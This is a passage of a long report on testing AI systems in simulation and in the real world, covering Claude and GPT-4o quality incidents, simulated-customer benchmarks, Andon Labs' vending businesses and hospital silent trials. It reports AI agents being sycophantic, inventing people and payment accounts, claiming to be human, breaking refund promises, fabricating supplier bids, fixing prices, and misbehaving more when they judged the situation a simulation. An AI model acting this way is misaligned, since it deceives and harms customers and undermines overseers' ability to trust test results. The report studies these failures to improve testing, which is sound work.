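Anthropic tested the new length limits for several weeks, and the tests it chose showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April, four days after releasing them.

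When engineers run many tests, the score on one may drop by chance, though this is less likely when the same test's score drops for two models. By the formula above, detecting a drop in the pass rate from 80% to 77% takes about 1,500 questions per version, so a team with a few hundred could easily miss it.

Some customers reported far larger losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team found a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3% figure, which is the effect of one instruction on one test. Kennedy's team counted defects, security problems and completed tasks in its own work.

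### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after trying it on real users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that tests on stored questions generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which compare results from separate groups of users given different versions. The small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

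Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the quantitative results instead and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began to withdraw it.

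A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it measured things like thumbs-up ratings, which people often give to answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the update, and it thinks this contributed to the fault. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Even a live trial with real users can miss a fault that those users enjoy at first.

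### Which faults a better copy could have caught

The judgements in the table, one for each fault, are based on the companies' explanations. No one has checked them by rerunning the faults in an improved copy.

| Fault | Could a better copy have caught it? | What the test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Probably, but perhaps not its later scale | The live routing software, a realistic mix of requests, and separate scores for each kind of server |
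| Stray foreign characters | Probably | Many replies from the affected chips and a search for unexpected characters |
| Most likely word dropped | Possibly | Live batch sizes and a comparison with correct results |
| Less reasoning by default | No | Users' views on speed against quality |
| Earlier reasoning lost | Yes | A break of over an hour, several more turns, and the affected display settings |
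| Limits on reply length | Yes | The broader tests that later found the drop |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Partly | A test for sycophancy, and the judgement to block a release that users liked |

Only the change in default reasoning clearly needed real users to detect it, and a few hundred trying both settings might have been enough. Large numbers of users mattered more for the rare faults of 2025, because their traffic produced unusual combinations of request, chip and load that nobody had thought to test. Shadow traffic can reproduce many of these combinations, but catching the routing fault would have required copying requests before they reached the router.

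The copies that would have caught these faults are easier to describe in hindsight. A tester who does not suspect a problem with idle sessions has no particular reason to include an hour's break in a test. Although Anthropic could list every setting that differs between its internal and public builds, it had no way to list every situation its users might be in.

### Why live monitoring was slow as well

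Anthropic was slow to diagnose the problems even after they reached real users. The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic released a fix, and the lower reasoning setting stayed in place for 34 days. In both years, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish early complaints from normal variation in feedback.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in 1,000 healthy conversations leads to a complaint, compared with one in 100 degraded conversations. If 0.8% of conversations are degraded, complaints rise from 1 to about 1.07 per 1,000, which nobody would notice in an ordinary week. If 16% are degraded, complaints rise to about 2.4 per 1,000. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August 2025 but did not immediately connect them with that day's load change, because the change looked routine and two other faults were producing different symptoms.

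Complaints are also unreliable evidence. Willison (2025) points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that claims that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, so some scepticism was reasonable. But it did harm in 2026. A week before Anthropic's explanation, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described users on several forums trading measurements to work out what had changed. Nolan reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

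Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis in 2025 by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not read the answers that had gone wrong (Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025, citing the postmortem). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, says that detailed user reports helped isolate the faults. In 2026, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had begun doing less research before editing code. The symptoms fit the three changes well, according to InfoQ, though the 2026 postmortem does not confirm every claim in her analysis.

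A retailer can check a refund quote against its written policy, so it should be able to detect wrong answers sooner than Anthropic could detect slightly worse code. If it relies on complaints instead, it will learn little from a cautious live exercise. At the complaint rates above, degrading the agent for 1% of customers raises complaints by about 9%, so the support team could fail to raise an alarm because the exercise was too small. The retailer could test the team more safely by adding simulated complaints to a practice queue at the rate a full failure would produce.

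## Simulated customers compared with 451 real people

Most tests of customer-service agents on staging copies use a language model to play the customer, as He and colleagues did for their airline. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) put the cost at about six cents a conversation. In early 2026, two studies replaced the model with people to find out how much the results would change.

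### How τ-bench works

Both studies used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, created the test, which has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

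A language model receives these instructions and plays the customer. The agent cannot see the instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants. It also has to look up the order, follow the shop's written policy and use tools that change a database. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct result and whether the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

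### Replacing the simulator with people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people online to play the customer in 165 tasks. Three people did each task, chatting with the agent and then filling in a survey. The researchers also ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so only the customer changed.

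The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable of the 31 simulators. Its failure rate with that simulator was 22.2% instead of 36.4%, so a test using it alone would have missed nearly four in ten of the failures. The agent did worse with four models that developers had trained specially to imitate people than it did with real people. The researchers think this was because those models followed the task instructions badly, not because they were more realistic.

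To measure how closely each simulator resembled people, the researchers averaged six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour: style, how the customer shares information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. One compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and one compares survey answers. The score for each behaviour is

2 × min(m, h) ÷ (m + h) × 100,

where m is how common the behaviour is in the simulator and h how common it is in people. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, for example, which gives a score of about 48.

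Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7 on average, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More than 40% of that gap comes from style. On reactions to errors, which probably matter more in a failure exercise, DeepSeek scored 87.6, against 93.5 between people. A retailer choosing a simulator should therefore look at the separate scores. It also shouldn't assume that a newer model is better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 overall and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

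### How the customers behaved

The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the more widely used simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Include a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more information at once than real people. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

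In an airline task, the agent brought up a reservation for the wrong trip. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and later repeated it. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent pointed out that a reservation did not match the trip GPT-4o had described. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

Zhou and colleagues did not inject any faults, so it is an inference that these differences would matter more when the AI is failing. But it is easy to see how they could change the course of an incident at the retailer:

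- A customer who types "boots split, want refund" has not said when they bought them. A degraded agent may guess, while a simulated customer who volunteers the date makes the right answer easier to find.
- If a fault makes the agent forget earlier messages, a customer who explains everything in the first message may never trigger it.
- A polite customer who accepts a mistake gives the support team nothing to notice.
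- A customer who suggests another approach may rescue the agent, whereas one who keeps repeating "wrong" may give up and phone, which adds to the queue for human staff.

Experiments that vary the simulated customer give this some support. In *ECom-Bench* (2025), the same agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with calm, patient and clear customers and 40.0% with angry, impatient and vague ones. This comparison used only 20 tasks, which the researchers had picked because the customer's manner made a difference. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) reports that customers who gave a wrong detail and corrected it in the next message cut success rates to less than half. The agents had often changed a ticket or issued a payment before the correction arrived, and did not undo it.

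### Customers who leave or believe the mistake

τ-bench's simulated customer cannot lose interest, because its instructions fix what it wants. A paid role-player has much the same limitation. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, got around this with 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A simulator read the start of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both the real message and the simulated one.

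Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. One real customer wrote only "Busy", where the simulator asked about the price. Telling the simulator it could be uninterested or impatient made it resist about as often as real customers on average, but it then resisted too much when playing customers who went on to buy.

Refund requests differ from sales calls, so the gap may not be the same size. But if simulated customers also stay too long in a refund exercise, the retailer will overestimate how many people hear the agent correct itself. The airline test by He and colleagues had the same risk.

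Other customers stay but don't notice that the answer is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real ChatGPT users with simulators at the same point in the same conversations. When the assistant had agreed with something false that the user had said, 12.2% of real users who replied raised an objection. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna objected 58.1% of the time, even though this meant contradicting what the person it was playing had said. Another model judged which statements were false, and may have made mistakes.

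This is close to the retailer's problem, where a customer asks for cash at six weeks and the stand-in agrees. A simulated customer given the policy could point out the mistake much sooner than real customers would. The model won't have the retailer's own rule unless somebody supplies it, so testers should leave the rule out of its instructions.

The Carnegie Mellon survey also suggests that people miss mistakes. Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. In some of these, the agent had probably found a valid solution that the scoring program did not accept. In others, participants may have missed the error because they could not see the final database. Real customers who miss such an error don't complain until the parcel or bank statement arrives.

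### Errors in both directions

A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in τ-bench's shop, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The first test measured how much the choice of simulator matters. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A retailer that switched simulators between two exercises could mistake the 9-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

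The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer, then picked 18 tasks for the comparison with people, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulator's average of 50%. But they succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulator had never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five (60%). Across the six levels, the simulator's success rate was off by an average of 15.1 points.

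Some of this is probably chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and then look impossible. New runs of such a task would also do better without any change to the simulator. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran it again, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the new instruction, but with only five runs per task, chance could explain much of it.

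The differences between groups of Americans are more convincing. The average error was 11.7 points for white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). This gap in success rates was widest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% against 52.1%), although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age range took part. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. A retailer that relied on this simulator would therefore get the least accurate results for some of the customers its agent already serves badly.

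Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who caused the failure. The agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Human customers usually caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. This suggests that a degraded agent would be harder to spot in a live shop, where many conversations fail even when the agent is working properly.

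### Telling a simulator to be more difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which was to describe real customers to the simulator and ask it to behave like them. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual instructions | New instructions |
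|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that suggest a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Overall likeness score | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it became twice as uncertain as real people, and used fewer emotional words even though it was told to show frustration. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with real people. The experiment was small and tried only one set of instructions, so a better set might work. But a retailer can't assume that telling its simulated customers to be angry will make them more realistic.

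In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the instruction to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

### How far to trust the human comparison

The 451 people also differed from real customers. They were paid to play a role, so they had less reason to get angry or leave than people spending their own money. All lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had played the role badly. In a check, it rejected six of 40 conversations that one of the researchers had judged acceptable. The filter may have removed some of the terse or uncooperative people who most resemble difficult customers, in which case the true gap would be larger.

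The people talked to only one agent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the agent, five of the simulators ranked in much the same order, but no people did the tasks with it. The behavioural figures are approximate because they come from searches for words and patterns. The score for reactions to errors, for instance, counts words such as "useless" or "instead" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

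Some of τ-bench's tasks were faulty too. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists a cleaned version of the airline test that keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. The current version, announced in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, includes corrections to all the original domains. The faults make the exact success rates doubtful, but they affect the comparison less because people and simulators did the same tasks.

Simulated customers have become better at following their instructions. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made the task impossible in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests a banking agent, this happened in 4 of 194 conversations (2%). But a simulated customer that always follows its instructions may still behave differently from a real one.

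### Checking a simulator with fewer people

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons between agents, because simulations are fast and repeatable. They suggest that people then do a smaller set of tasks, covering each domain and both easy and hard cases, to see whether the agents' ranking holds.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the error the retailer wants to catch. By the formula used above for Claude's quality tests, about 80 conversations with people and 80 with the simulator are enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. Detecting the smaller gap between 65% and 70% takes about 700 of each.

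For a failure exercise, real people need to talk to the degraded stand-in as well as the healthy agent, because a simulator that resembles people when the agent works may not react as they do when it breaks. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) varied the traits of both the user and the AI in conversations where their goals partly conflicted. The user's personality influenced the results most in simulation, but the AI's traits mattered more with real people. Simulated customers may therefore underreact when the agent is degraded, since that changes the AI's traits.

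A good likeness score does not rule this out. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten different faults, for example by telling them to approve broken work. The behavioural part of the Carnegie Mellon score detected none of the ten. A set of measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed detected all ten, but they had also chosen the faults. Their simulated users were commissioning things like web apps rather than asking for refunds.

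The retailer could measure how often real people question a wrong quote by asking 100 volunteers to request refunds on made-up orders in the staging copy. It would tell them only afterwards that the agent is faulty. If, for example, 20 volunteers questioned the quote and 60 of 100 simulated customers did, the retailer should expect about a third as many objections in a real failure as the simulation predicts, and perhaps fewer, since volunteers may be more alert than ordinary customers.

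## One business run in simulation and in an office: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run much the same small business in a simulation and in a real office. Its founders say in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that the first office shop used almost exactly the simulation's code, with the simulated sales removed. Nobody injected faults in either setting, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about failure exercises. But the agents failed often enough on their own to show which problems a simulated business can reproduce.

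### How the simulated vending machine works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that has 12 slots and costs $2 a day to run. The agent can search the web for products, email wholesalers, and check its stock and bank balance. A second agent plays the helper who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices.

Each action moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a list of sales and any new emails. If it writes to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply, using information about that company from the web. Goods arrive a few days after an order.

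The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a normal price, the number of sales per day at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Expected sales are roughly

normal sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − normal price) ÷ normal price] × adjustments for weekday, month, weather and variety.

The program then adds random noise and limits sales to what is in the machine. Suppose a drink normally costs $2, sells ten cans a day and has an elasticity of −1.5 (invented figures). If the agent raises the price by 20%, to $2.40, sales fall to about seven cans a day. The loop is therefore closed for prices, because the agent's choices change its later sales. But the formula doesn't simulate customers asking for a discount or ordering something the machine doesn't stock.

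The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run, counting cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale price. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,217.93. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.05.

Sonnet's average hides some total failures, including a run in which it sold nothing. These failures usually began when the agent told the helper to fill the machine on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It received only an automatic reminder to carry on, and never resumed trading.

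### A real shop with pretend wholesalers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the office version, which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in early 2025. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Employees could message the agent on Slack to request products or report problems.

Real customers paid real money, but Andon Labs' staff played the wholesalers without telling the agent. The agent's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment. The staff also stocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

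Backlund says they had expected the agent to study sales figures and try out new snacks. But one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, and others then asked for them too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them at a loss. These sales caused the largest fall in the shop's value.

Employees also talked the agent into giving them discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away some items. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.

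On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person, at the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting in which security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke, and it returned to normal. Anthropic does not know why the episode began or ended.

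### Which failures needed people

| Failure | Simulated vending machine | Office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on false information | Treated orders as delivered before they arrived | Cited a conversation that never happened |
| Escalating a small problem | Reported a $2 fee to the FBI | Sent alarmed emails to security |
| Missing easy profits | Bought new stock while old stock sat in storage | Turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15 |
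| Giving discounts under pressure | Could not happen, as customers could not write | Frequent |
| Chasing a craze at a loss | Could not happen, as no customer could start one | Tungsten cubes |
| Inventing a payment account | No occasion, as customers paid automatically | For a time |
| Claiming to be a person | No customer to tell | For about a day |

The simulation showed that an agent could lose track of the facts and then make things worse, but it could not show how this would look to a customer. In at least one simulated run, for example, the agent signed its emails with a human name, and no real person was there to ask who it was.

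Petersson says in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that human customers were the biggest reason for the difference between the two settings, because their conversations with the agent "created all of these strange scenarios". He adds in Latent Space that the model had been trained as an assistant, so it tended to do whatever a customer asked.

The types of failure are better evidence for this explanation than the shop's losses are. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five simulated runs, so one shop losing money would be unsurprising even if the setting made no difference. The shop also used a newer model and different tools.

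The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's employees started trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* describes several attempts to trick the agent at each site on most days, and says this may make the trials less realistic. Ordinary shoppers would probably try fewer tricks, though a fraudster with money at stake might try harder.

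Mistakes were also easy to undo. During a "happy hour", one agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer use the credit to pay the $1,000. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After somebody asked whether the shop could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders. A public retailer could not count on customers accepting such cancellations. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

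Slow replies from people also caused trouble. In one shop, customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff paid by hand, and the staff did not respond for some time. A supervising agent then filled its notes with warnings of a "nuclear" payment crisis and created a series of pointless tasks. A retailer could easily reproduce this delay on a staging copy by telling staff to leave the agent's requests unanswered for an hour.

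### New tools and a supervising agent

Anthropic's 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a much better business. Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. They gave the agent records of its customers and orders, showed it what each item had cost, and let it collect payment before ordering. They also told it to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the agent opened shops in New York and London.

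Anthropic considers the checking procedure one of the most effective changes. It was less impressed by the supervising agent, "Seymour Cash", which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. A retailer that has a second AI approve refunds should therefore test whether that AI accepts the degraded agent's mistakes.

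Employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. During a vote on the supervisor's name, one employee convinced the shop agent that a human colleague had been elected chief executive. Both agents were also ready to agree in advance on a price for onions they would buy months later, until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts.

It is hard to tell how much each change helped, because the model, tools and instructions all changed and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic eventually brought in reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* to find new weaknesses. If a live trial keeps using the same testers, the agent may seem to improve when the testers have only lost interest. Repeating some of the early tricks word for word would help to show whether the agent had improved.

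### Shops and cafés in 2026

According to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), by June 2026 Petersson doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than the AI. Andon Labs had by then moved on to businesses with human workers. At its San Francisco store, an agent called Luna hired two people, although Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

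Luna lost track of its scheduling tool, started keeping the rota in its own notes, and closed the shop at weekends even though the tool showed staff booked to work. When asked why, it said the team needed a rest. In Stockholm, the agent running a café bought a lot of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and they rotted. A simulated vending machine with no employees or fresh food could not have revealed either problem.

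Andon Labs could also compare two models at the café. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), which summarises a talk by the company, reports that Google's Gemini lost about $6,000 over several months, partly by agreeing to requests such as 99% discounts. OpenAI's GPT replaced it and was much harder to manipulate. It also refused to give free items to an influencer with 17,000 followers who had offered to promote the café.

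But the comparison was unfair, because Gemini ran the café while publicity about the opening was attracting unusual customers. A simulation could have given both models the same customers.

Handling many requests at once also caused failures. Before a conference, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made and then ordered everything the night before the event. A simulation with many customers writing at once might have revealed these failures, but the original Vending-Bench had no customers who could write to the agent.

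### Putting live failures back into the simulation

The second version of the simulation draws on the real shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year with delays and with suppliers that act against the agent's interests. Simulated customers can now complain and ask for refunds. But the purchases are still simulated, so the main difference that Petersson identified remains.

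Recent models rarely break down as the early ones did, and they earn far more. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017.59 in the simulated year. The previous record was $5,478.16. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, in a version where several agents run competing machines. These results are not directly comparable with those from the first version of the benchmark, which had shorter runs and was scored differently.

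The models' failures have changed from confusion to misconduct. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, because "every dollar matters". Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in the same competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

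Andon Labs can also turn a single live failure into a repeatable test. It copies the complete state of a working agent, including its past conversations, and runs the copy from that point in a simulation. It calls these copies digital clones. They resemble digital twins, but they don't keep updating to match the business after they are made.

A radio station run by Gemini played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches when someone asked for it. Andon Labs then repeated the request to clones using different models. ZenML reports that Grok 4.3 agreed more than 90% of the time and Gemini about half the time, while Claude Opus and GPT always refused. The clones showed how often each model would repeat the failure, which the live incident could not.

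The retailer could do the same after its live agent misquotes a refund. It could save the conversation and order records from just before the mistake, then run a hundred continuations with the old instructions and a hundred with new ones. This would test fairly well whether the new instructions fix the agent's reply. After a few more messages, though, the result would depend on simulated customers, who in the founders' experience differ greatly from real ones.

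A retailer can adapt an existing simulation of a business. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several of online stores and one of a supermarket. The retailer would still have to add its own refund rules and the kinds of trouble its staff have seen.

### Agents that suspect a simulation

Some of this misconduct may occur because the models have worked out that the people they deal with are simulated. Radio Royal quotes Andon Labs as saying that this "seems likely" for Opus 4.6. The evidence is clearer for a later model, Claude Fable 5, which reasons in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

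A remark like this could be an excuse for something the model would have done anyway. Andon Labs therefore also told a model outright that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected no one. Backlund says the model then behaved even worse, though he gives no figures. In OpenAI's tests, the usual worry was that a model would behave better if it recognised a test. A simulation can evidently overstate or understate live misconduct, so a retailer cannot treat its results as a safe upper or lower limit.

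Besides suspicion, a model's instructions affect its behavior. Petersson says that models became more aggressive when told to put profit above everything else, and stopped misbehaving when told that only ethics counted. Training matters too. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. In further simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

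Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If the model had concluded that nothing in a simulation matters, it would have had no reason to refuse.

Nobody has shown whether these models would cheat real customers as readily. In 2025, Andon Labs found that the agents in its real shops deceived people mostly by inventing things to please them, such as a pricing team with four named members. But those agents used older models, so the contrast may have little to do with the setting. Digital clones could help settle the question, because an agent copied from a real shop has a genuine history and no immediate sign that anything has changed. When Andon Labs asked one clone whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it was running a real store.

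### A live trial with people who have agreed to it

An office shop lets an agent deal with real people while limiting what it can lose. Anthropic's agent had to ask a person before buying anything. A human reviewer stopped one of Andon Labs' shop agents from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms that a customer had asked for. The seven machines had taken in only about $14,000 by August 2025.

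The retailer could build something similar for its refund exercise. Suppose it invites 100 employees to use a staff shop for two months, tells them that the agent may sometimes be faulty and promises to reimburse any losses. In the sixth week, it replaces the agent with the degraded stand-in. If each employee can claim one refund of at most $50, refunds cannot total more than $5,000.

By the formula used for replay, a trial with 100 people has a 95% chance of including at least one who does something that 3% of people would do, but only about a 10% chance for something that one person in 1,000 would do. The trial could therefore reveal common reactions, such as telling colleagues about a lucrative mistake, but it would be a poor way to look for rare ones. The retailer could then add the reactions it finds to the simulation and repeat them thousands of times.

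The retailer should ask half the employees to shop normally and the other half to try to exploit the agent. Otherwise, it won't know whether a loss came from an ordinary misunderstanding or from a game like the tungsten cubes. Employees should also have to complain through the public helpline, because messaging a friend on the support team would skip the delay that real customers face.

If the support team catches the fault within a day and can find everyone affected, a trial with a small group of outside volunteers becomes easier to justify. If it doesn't, the retailer has spent a few thousand dollars to find a serious weakness and can fix it before involving any customers. A good result will probably be optimistic, because employees who are certain to get their money back have less reason to plan around a refund or to be angry when it doesn't arrive.

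## Hospitals: silent trials, and doctors given deliberately wrong AI advice

A hospital often cannot undo a wrong treatment, so medical researchers have mostly relied on two designs that are safer than live tests. In a silent trial, an AI reads real patients' data as it arrives, but doctors do not see its output. In the other design, doctors receive AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, about written cases or a mannequin instead of real patients.

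Giving doctors wrong advice on purpose is a form of fault injection. Silent trials rarely include injected faults, but one in Toronto revealed an unplanned fault.

### A kidney model that flagged everybody

A silent trial is medicine's form of shadow traffic. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" among its other names. They consider the field's lack of evidence from the hospitals where an AI will be used to be a major gap.

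*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented early example from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. It was not the first, because the researchers followed a three-stage plan that the hospital already used. Their model estimates from a single ultrasound scan whether an infant with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, will need surgery. Some cases clear up by themselves. To find out which, doctors repeat the scans every three to six months, often for several years, and may order tests that involve radiation and painful catheters.

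The researchers used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the model told the two groups apart. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original scans. Between August and December 2020, a research team ran it on 523 new scans while the clinical team treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. Its AUC on the new scans was 0.50. At the cut-off the researchers had set earlier, the model flagged every kidney, including all 387 that did not need surgery.

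The researchers suspected that two differences in the new patients might explain the low AUC. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), and a larger share of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

The cause turned out to be the file format. The original scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Cropping and processing the new scans like the originals did not help. When the researchers also converted them to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85.

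They had found this fix by trying changes on the same 523 scans, which could have inflated the result. So they retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans, where the AUC was 0.91. The model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that needed no surgery.

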